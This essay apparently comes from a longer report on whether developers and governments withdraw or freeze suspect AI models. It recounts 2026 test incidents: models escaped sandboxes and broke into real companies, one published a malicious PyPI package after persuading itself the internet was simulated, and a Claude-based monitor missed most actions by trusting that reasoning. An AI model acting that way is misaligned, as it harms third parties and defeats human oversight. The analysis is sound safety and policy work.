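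OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for good only when few people still wanted it. That fits the prediction, but companies retire any old product this way, and the new safeguards may have made the model safer in the meantime. The lawsuits allege that GPT-4o harmed people by agreeing with them and drawing them into emotional reliance. If so, some people fought to keep the model because of the fault itself, a complication that the gas and aluminium cases don't have.

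### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and fetch a hidden piece of data. Developers run them with the usual safeguards off to find out what the model itself can do.

OpenAI disclosed its case first. Its models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test.

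The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left an internet connection open, while the instructions told Claude that there was none. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

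Claude Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it in under an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

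Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case among test runs that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems that January. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5, this time deliberately allowing internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

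Meta and Google had also used Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability to get into one outside organisation. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

### What Anthropic judged misaligned

In July, Anthropic called its cybersecurity incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that the models had been mistaken, perhaps understandably, about where they were. Six weeks later, it withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

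The new assessment relied largely on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the recorded run, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to stop Mythos 5, although the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the run without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

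Anthropic identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way from Mythos 5, because it knew its target was real and assumed without checking that it was allowed to attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often.

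Anthropic did not find that the model had aims of its own. Claude worked only on the exercise, did not coordinate with other copies and did not try to hide what it had done. Anthropic therefore regarded the incidents as severe cases of faults it already knew about. Mythos 5 was misaligned in the sense that it did things its developer did not intend, but it was far from the patient schemer that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined.

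Anthropic first interpreted the incidents charitably, which suited the company, much as Berlin's interpretation of the 2009 gas dispute had suited Germany. But Anthropic wrote this interpretation within a week of finding the incidents. It then tested the claim and published a conclusion that was worse for its own product, which a company would be unlikely to do if dependence kept it from seeing problems.

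Google has given much less reason to trust its verdict. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, that there was no damage, and that Google didn't consider the behaviour misalignment. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The original stop may therefore have been luck, and Gemini's single stop could have been too.

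Much of the delay in recognition occurred because nobody was looking. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. They cleaned up the affected system, and the security tests resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face within a week, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

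Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. Anthropic's monitoring system, built on another Claude model, reads transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because it relied on the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. With those statements removed, it flagged about half.

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. Training for the first included exercises that set the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure. Training for the second left these exercises out, and employees found that version much more usable. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose the second version and now considers that a mistake.

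This resembles the flattering GPT-4o update. In both cases a developer had a faint warning and strong evidence that people would enjoy the product, and went ahead despite the warning. No customer depended on either version yet, so dependence can't explain the decision, and the wish to please future customers was enough to produce it.

### What happened to the models

The table shows what the developers reported doing with the models themselves.

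| Model | Who could use it | What the developer reported doing with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | OpenAI staff | Deactivated and encrypted it, and barred researchers from it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | Described no such step |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners | Planned new rules for partners, who still had it on 31 August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Customers | Described no withdrawal |
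| Anthropic's internal research model | Anthropic staff | Described no withdrawal |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Released in July | Promised an investigation |
| Gemini | Version not named | Described changes to testing only |

Developers mostly stopped tests, training and work on unreleased models, sometimes at real sacrifice. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found signs of a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, and that some were still on hold at the end of August. Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks a model in real time when it tries to escape a test, and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules. It did not mention withdrawing any released model, and Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, remained available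 to customers.

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) called the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety. It did so partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a critical cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Before disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model that escaped a test and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

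In August, while still investigating the break-in, OpenAI gave security defenders a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). In testing, it answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, in the same week that its own incident came to light.

Outsiders more often asked questions than demanded that a model be withdrawn. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester asked, among many other things, how likely the model was to behave the same way with its normal safeguards on (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She called for federal testing standards but didn't ask Meta to take the model down.

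The EU's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and formally requested more, though legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Fines alone would leave the models in service, as they left HSBC's branches open.

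It is unclear how customers reacted. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead said that the incidents had eroded trust and that buyers now cared more about security when choosing a supplier. He expected the developers to lose business as a result, but gave no figures for customers who had left.

### Dependence or a fair judgement

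A developer may have kept these models in service because it needed the revenue and its customers needed the product. It may also have reasonably concluded from the evidence that the danger to customers was small and that it could fix the fault.

Considerable evidence supports the second explanation. The break-ins happened during tests in which developers had removed the safeguards and told the models to attack something. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through the filters that ship with Fable 5 and found that the filters would have blocked all three. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during such a test more than 100-fold.

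In the threshold model, safeguards like these reduce *L*. In the invented example of an actor that is easy to do without, *C* is 10, *L* is 500 and the threshold is 2%. If safeguards cut the possible loss by a factor of 100, *L* falls to 5, which is less than *C*. Withdrawing the model would then be a mistake even if it were certainly faulty.

The reassurance is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, OpenAI measured the reduction on one test that it designed after the event. Second, the fault may also occur outside security work. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in about 60% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The danger to customers depends largely on how often they set such impossible tasks by accident, which Anthropic doesn't know.

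OpenAI locked away the research model, which had no customers, but reported no such step for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been open to the public since 10 July, according to Itdaily's *'Escaped' OpenAI models infiltrate Hugging Face during testing*. This difference is not clear evidence of dependence, because a developer with no interest in revenue might well have made the same choices. The research model had led the break-in, while Sol reproduced one exploit and copied some private data into a public dataset.

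More generally, released models usually have both customers and safeguards, so when a developer keeps them running and pauses everything else, either could explain the decision.

The arguments from safeguards and mass reliance hardly apply to Mythos 5, which was in service without the cybersecurity filters and had few users. It had also behaved worst. In a recreation of the capture-the-flag incident, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had wanted to withdraw one model with little disruption, Mythos 5 was the obvious choice, yet partners still had it a month after the disclosure. The government had switched off the same model in June on much weaker public evidence.

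Perhaps Anthropic trusted its partners to supervise the model. Or perhaps the few users needed it badly, since they included companies that run critical infrastructure and were using it to find security flaws in their own systems. The number of users is a poor measure of *C*, because a hundred such organisations may have more to lose than a million people who use a chatbot to edit emails.

A fair test would compare models with the same fault, the same safeguards and an equally bad record, but very different numbers of dependent users. Suppose, using invented figures, that if dependence matters, developers withdraw 80% of such models when few people rely on them and 40% when many do, and that if it doesn't, they withdraw 60% of both. The chance that a developer withdraws the little-used model in a matched pair and keeps the popular one is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, if dependence matters, and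 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, if it doesn't. Seeing this happen once should move an observer from even odds to 2 to 1 that dependence matters, and seeing it in five independent pairs should move the odds to 32 to 1. One well-matched pair would therefore be only weak evidence, and OpenAI's pair is not well matched.

The timing of a switch could also help show why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in service. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Once partners could move to Mythos 5.1, a similar model that misbehaved less than half as often, their reliance on Mythos 5 was a poor reason to keep it. A quick switch after 1 September would suggest that Anthropic had been waiting for a substitute. If it kept offering Mythos 5 long afterwards, it more likely never thought the danger serious.

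Judgements from people with no commercial interest in the models would also be useful. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has given METR broad access to its transcripts and staff. If such investigators reviewed the same evidence and said they would have kept the models in service, the developers' decisions would look much more like honest judgement.

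The most direct evidence would be what managers wrote to each other when they decided to keep a model in service. In the HSBC case, similar emails took nearly four years to become public. The lawsuits over GPT-4o, or a formal European investigation of the break-ins, might reveal records about AI models sooner.

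## Whether every copy of a suspect model can be frozen

After the break-ins of 2026, the developers decided for themselves whether to keep their models in service. Suppose that next time a government orders everyone to stop using one popular model immediately, because some evidence suggests it is misaligned. Freezing the model means stopping every copy from running without deleting any, so that people can start it again if the suspicion proves wrong. How many copies the government could freeze depends first on where they are.

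### Where the copies are

A model is a large file of numbers, its weights, plus the software that runs it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, several cloud companies may run it for customers, and aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests to a suitable host. Copies can also exist on machines that none of these companies controls.

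| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Hours | Send it a request |
| Cloud resellers | Each cloud company | Hours | Send a request in each region |
| Customers' own machines, including classified ones | Whoever runs the machines | Hours, or months if they insist on a replacement first | Inspect the machines |
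| Fine-tuned versions | Whoever hosts them | Hours, once somebody has found them | Compare the weights with the original |
| Products that call the model unseen | The model's host or the product's maker | As soon as the host stops | Ask the maker |
| Open-weight downloads | Everyone who has a copy | Never completely | No reliable way |
| Stolen copies | The thief | Not until somebody finds them | No reliable way |

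The developer's own service is the easiest to stop. Fable 5's public service went offline less than five hours after the order of June 2026, and any customer could confirm this by sending a request and getting an error. But an error doesn't show whether the developer's staff are still using the model to write code or train its successor.

Even a developer has no single switch that turns off a powerful AI system. It can turn off individual servers, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that such a system runs across many of them. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

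Cloud resellers can act almost as quickly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude models, and in June Amazon cut off access in every region the same evening Anthropic asked it to.

The developer cannot freeze a copy that runs on a customer's own machines, but the customer can stop it quickly unless, like the Pentagon, the customer insists on installing a replacement first. To check that the copy has stopped, an outsider would need permission to inspect the machines, which very few people could get for a classified network.

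Customers also fine-tune models, training them further on their own examples to do a particular job better. If a customer did this on a cloud company's servers, that company can stop the new version along with the original. Distilled models are harder to freeze. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's answers, so comparing its weights with the original's would show no match. An order that named only the original would not cover the distilled model, which may have learned some of the original's faults.

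Many people use a model without knowing it, because a product they bought sends requests to it in the background. These requests fail as soon as the host stops the model, so a freeze affects these products even if nobody has a list of them. But a hospital or an insurer may discover its dependence only when something breaks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had built the suspended models into their production work and had to stop in the middle of a task in June.

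An AI agent can't decide on its next step once the model behind it has stopped, but programs it has already scheduled may keep running, and its passwords still work. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, but it helps only firms that installed it beforehand.

No one can shut off every copy of an open-weight model. By late 2025, 90 companies were running models for customers, mostly open-weight ones, up from 27 companies early that year. Some models were available from more than 20 companies. A government could order the hosts on its territory to stop serving a model, which would limit its use because many people lack suitable hardware to run it themselves.

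A freeze could not reach private copies. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running them takes only a few GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. Programmers could copy and publish the software at almost no cost, and the government had largely given up the controls by 2000.

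A thief's copy is just as hard to stop, and it may go undetected. If a leak had reached only a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might prevent it from spreading, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that they had succeeded. For future systems that could copy themselves to new servers, he cites a RAND report that explored shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

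### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Anyone who still has the weights can restart a frozen model, so a frightened government might order the developer to delete them instead. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Developers train a large model by running many copies of it on different chips, and they save snapshots of the weights throughout. Even a tamper-proof record of the training wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, because somebody might recover the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. The developer would find this easier than any outsider, and it has the most to gain from keeping a copy.

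A small chance of failure for each copy adds up. If there are 1,000 copies and backups, and each has a 99.9% chance of being deleted, the chance that all of them are deleted is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 100 copies, it is about 90%.

How much a leftover copy matters depends on what people fear. If the model gives customers bad advice, removing 99.9% of the copies removes nearly all of the harm. If it can spread by itself or help to build a more dangerous successor, one remaining copy may be enough to cause the harm they fear.

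Barnett worries mainly about rival states, which may suspect each other of keeping a dangerous model even after both have deleted it. He concludes that governments would then have to monitor the chips and check that they run only approved models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which are hard to hide, but to control its use, governments would have to find every cluster of even a few GPUs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that manufacturers would have to make it much harder to defeat and countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip.

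### Who may order a stop

The European Union has the most explicit power. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act says the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have.

The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), and it can impose fines. An amendment to the Act that took effect six days earlier gives extra time for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not for general-purpose models, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

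The text of the article would allow the Commission to order a recall quickly. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it can order a recall without one if the recall is "necessary and appropriate". Talks with the company beforehand are optional.

In practice the Commission would probably move slowly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers as a sequence, from requests for documents to tests of the model and then restrictions. It also describes the AI Office, which would do this work for the Commission, as badly short of staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

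On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, which it would need to know before recalling them.

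The power may not apply to a model that stays inside the company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026, and a recall only takes a product off the market. A developer could arguably comply with a recall and still use the model for its own research.

American law restricts models through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence to supply a particular product to foreigners. The June order was such a letter, and it became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that could reliably check nationality would be free to keep offering the suspect model to Americans.

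In January 2025 the US government issued a broader rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the next administration rescinded it that May. An executive order of June 2026 set up government reviews of leading models before release, which is too early to help with a model that falls under suspicion after a year in service.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services let regulators order a company to suspend a service within the country. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing has its own export controls and could restrict future generations of Chinese models. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including the deployment of restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect open-weight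 models that people abroad have downloaded.

Each of these orders binds only companies that the government issuing it can punish. The country where the developer is based can stop a hosted model worldwide, but other countries can only block access for their own users. If the EU recalled an American model, customers in Brazil and Japan would keep using it.

A government that freezes a hosted model may also weaken its power to do so again, by persuading foreign customers to move to open-weight models, which nobody can freeze. The United States could similarly deny others GPS in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems.

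### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban late that month after OpenAI responded. Two economists used the sudden ban to measure how much programmers lost without the service.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days after the ban with the same weekdays before it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries alike, such as the approach of Easter.

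The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they got slightly less routine work done, such as resolving reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found hard to spot. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of programmers, summarises the result as no significant overall effect apart from fewer closed issues.

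An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported a much more alarming result, with output falling by around 50% for two working days and then recovering. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the fall was probably due to the time people spent finding ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make an Italian user appear to be in another country.

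The 50% fall was in only one measure, the chance that a programmer published a software release on a given day, and applied only to programmers who had listed an employer or other organisation. That chance averaged only 2.4%, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no statistically significant change. The 2024 paper, which replaces this version, describes its evidence on VPNs as tentative.

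The ban is therefore weak evidence either way about how much harm losing a model does. ChatGPT was four months old, the study covered four days, and Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Italy also blocked only a website, rather than freezing the model, and people could still reach the site by disguising their location.

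### How easily customers could switch

Businesses rely on AI models much more than they did in 2023. They mostly connect their own software to a model through an interface called an API and pay by the amount of text. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that this spending more than doubled in the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. It has presumably grown a great deal since.

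Many of these customers rely on one model. In records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms using several models still did more than 90% of their work with one, which suggests they were trying out the others and had no second supplier ready to take over.

The Azure figures may overstate dependence, because Microsoft's records wouldn't show whether a firm also bought models from Google or Amazon. They may also understate it, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two of them still depended on one developer. In a preliminary analysis of OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once.

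Switching models is often technically easy. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes leading models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, though it warns that customers could become locked in as AI companies sell them more than the bare model. Hosts have occasional outages, which are in effect small, unplanned freezes. OpenRouter lets customers name a fallback model in advance, so their requests can go elsewhere during an outage without anyone rewriting the software.

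Customers also change models often. The ten models that handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025 had not existed in February of that year. Most customers also do not need the best model. Ninety percent of the traffic went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of intelligence, while the best model scored above 0.7.

But people change models most readily when they choose to, and often stay with the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while rival developers' models lost very little. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that older models often keep some of their users even on OpenRouter, where swapping is easy. Testing a new model may be expensive, people may have built their applications around the old one, or they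 may prefer the old one for their particular work.

The substitutes are improving. In July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the government testers' simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. Losing one leading model might therefore set its users back by a few months. A government would still have to consider that an open-weight substitute can't be recalled if it turns out to be dangerous.

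The rivals would also need enough computers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at 50% in early 2025. If a frozen developer had half the market, the others would have to double their capacity to take over all its work. They could do this faster by using the servers the freeze left idle.

A rough formula gives an idea of the total cost. Suppose a freeze lasts *T* days and customers need *D* days to switch, during which they get nothing. After that, the fallback gives them a fraction *q* of the benefit they had before. If the frozen models provide a share *m* of the daily benefit that the economy gets from all AI, the loss, in days of that total benefit, is

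*m* × [*D* + (1 − *q*) × (*T* − *D*)].

The table applies this to a freeze of 30 days, with invented numbers.

| What the government freezes | Share of AI's benefit (*m*) | Days to switch (*D*) | Benefit kept afterwards (*q*) | Loss, in days of all AI's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 25% | 2 | 90% | 1.2 |
| All of one developer's models | 40% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Every model | 100% | – | 0% | 30 |

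In this example, freezing every model causes 25 times the loss of freezing one, even though that one provides a quarter of the benefit, because customers have nothing to switch to when every model is frozen. The true ratio could be higher, since firms that have let go of the people who used to do the work may be worse off without AI than they were before they adopted it.

### When the fallback has the same flaw

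The freeze in the first row works only if the fallback is safe. Customers who lose a model tend to move to the most closely related one, as they did in June 2026 when they went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. If the developer's training methods caused the suspected fault, that model may have it too. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the newer Mythos 5 impossible tasks, Sonnet 4.6 probed or crossed the boundary of its test environment even more often than Mythos 5.

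Switching to another developer may not solve the problem. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Developers train on much of the same public text and reward models for finishing tasks, and some models are distilled from other models' answers. Similar faults in rival models would therefore be unsurprising.

Related models can still differ a lot in how badly they behave. When Anthropic recreated its capture-the-flag incident, Claude Opus 5 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. A hidden aim that arose by accident in one training run might not appear in another model. Nobody knows how often several developers' models would share a serious flaw. Investigators could quickly test the fallback model in the situations where the suspect model misbehaved, though a model that hid its aims might pass.

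If models share flaws, a company may be slower to notice a problem as well as to act on it. When it uses one model to monitor a closely related one, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, both may make the same mistake.

In the threshold model, a shared flaw changes the decision. Let *s* be the chance that the fallback is hostile if the suspect model is. Suppose a freeze leaves no hidden copies. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Freezing only the suspect model costs *C* and leaves an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, because customers may have moved to an equally hostile fallback. Freezing every model removes that remaining loss but costs much more.

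The next table uses the losses of 1.2 and 30 from the example above. It assumes that *p* is 10% and that a hostile model would do harm equal to 120 days of AI's benefit.

| Choice | Expected cost if the fallback is certainly safe | Expected cost if there is a 95% chance that it shares the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 12 |
| Freeze the suspect model | 1.2 | 12.6 |
| Freeze every model | 30 | 30 |

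If the fallback is safe, freezing the suspect model is clearly right. If the fallback probably shares the flaw, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost, even though the suspect model is just as likely to be hostile as in the first case. This is because freezing one model achieves almost nothing, and freezing them all is too expensive unless *p* exceeds 25%. A government could therefore decide to do nothing without misreading any evidence, because its economy had come to depend on AI in general.

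The result depends on *L*, which the table holds constant. Hostile models from every developer could presumably do more harm than those from one. If a shared flaw did four times as much harm, the expected cost of doing nothing would rise to about 46, and freezing everything would be the best choice. So the government would need to estimate both how likely the flaw is and how far it extends, and it might have neither estimate when it had to decide.

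Freezing every model would be easier to check in one respect, because inspectors would only need to see that a data centre's chips have no power, whereas checking that it has stopped running a particular model requires knowing what the chips are computing. Barnett mentions powering down the chips as a last resort for rival states that don't trust subtler forms of monitoring, and notes that it would also end the economic benefit of existing AI. Neither kind of order would stop chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

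## Preparing to do without a system before it must be stopped

Much of the damage from freezing a suspect model depends on choices people made years earlier. A government that leaves the model running because a freeze would do too much damage is treating that damage as fixed. A hospital with its own generator loses little when the mains fail, because somebody bought and tested the generator while the power was still on.

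### Safe fallback

A proposal called safe fallback applies the same idea to AI. Regulators would require AI providers to keep a weaker but more trusted model ready, and to move customers to it while investigators examine a dangerous one. Every important use of AI would have its own plan. Some plans would only undo the latest software update, while others would require changes throughout a system, or a return to ordinary software or human staff.

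Suppose a company relies on a model to watch for intruders, and the model's developer gets credible reports that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The developer sends out a fallback notice and redirects the company's requests to an older model, using instructions already adapted for that model. The company calls in security experts to check the older model's work. The newer model returns once the developer has found and fixed the fault. The two companies have tested these steps beforehand.

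A developer left to itself would probably spend too little on fallbacks, because it earns the profit from keeping a model running while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Regulators would therefore need to make fallbacks compulsory.

In the earlier invented example, *L* was 500 and people started with a 1% suspicion. If a fallback cuts *C* from 100 to 10, they reach the threshold for acting much sooner.

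| How people read the evidence | Months to the threshold without a fallback | Months with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| They discount it | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| They discount it, and *C* rises 10% a month | never | 2.9 |

The fallback saves the most time for people who misread the evidence. They still misread it, but they act on a much smaller suspicion, so their mistake does harm for less time. This assumes that the older model is good enough to remove 90% of the cost and doesn't share the suspect model's flaw.

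### Who decides, and who has practised

Safe fallback addresses the harm a shutdown would cause, while Steve Newman's remedies in Second Thoughts mostly concern the people who have to order one. He would give the decision to an independent group, probably a government body, shielded from outside pressure. He compares this group to the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who decides when to destroy a failed rocket. The officer's job is to protect people on the ground, not to get the rocket into orbit.

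Newman also wants clear criteria for a shutdown to be set in advance, though he expects them to be difficult to write. Such criteria would make it harder to keep waiting for one more forecast, as NASA's managers did with Artemis. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking an alarm is a small example, because the agent stops if staff haven't decided by then. The rule is clear, as Newman asks, but the staff who apply it are not independent because they work for OpenAI.

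He recommends rehearsals because shutdowns go wrong in unexpected ways. A week after Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. The bot posted about drugs, then repeated one message several times a second until Microsoft took it down again.

Two more of Newman's remedies would limit dependence on AI. No single AI design should become too big to fail, and everyone should know that any advanced AI may be shut down, so that nobody uses it for critical work. It is probably too late to keep AI out of critical work, since the Pentagon used Claude in a war and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own software. Safe fallback seems more realistic, because people could use AI for critical work as long as they had a substitute. Even with every remedy in place, Newman considers shutdown an "extremely questionable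 safety plan", because events may move too fast and the AI may hide what it is doing.

Companies are working mainly on faster ways to stop an agent. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors notice sabotage. MuleSoft's kill switch lets a customer stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account. These measures could limit the damage a dangerous agent does, but they would not reduce the loss to a customer whose work depends on the agent when it is stopped.

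### How a bank plans for its own failure

Large banks have had to prepare plans for their own failure, which Investment Executive calls "living wills", since the financial crisis of 2008, when governments rescued several with public money. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, regulators and finance ministries, wrote the standards for them, which the G20 governments endorsed in 2011. The plans address the fear that a big bank's collapse would bring down others, the same fear that protected HSBC from a conviction in 2012.

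In a process called resolution, regulators take control of a failing bank and keep its essential services running, while its owners and lenders bear the losses. The main tool is bail-in, which turns some of the bank's debts into shares.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100. It owes 85 to depositors and 10 to holders of special bonds, which leaves 5 for the shareholders. It then loses 7. Its assets are now worth 93, but it owes 95, so it is insolvent. The regulator cancels the old shares and converts the bonds into new ones. The bank now owes only the 85 to depositors, so it is solvent again, with 8 left for the bondholders, who now own it. They have lost 2 of their 10, and the depositors have lost nothing.

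This works only if the bank sold enough of those bonds in good years. Regulators also need to value its assets within days, and foreign authorities have to recognise the conversion. A central bank must be ready to lend, because frightened customers may keep withdrawing money even after the bank is solvent again. For each of the biggest banks, the main regulators from different countries meet in a crisis management group to settle these matters in advance.

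### Credit Suisse, March 2023

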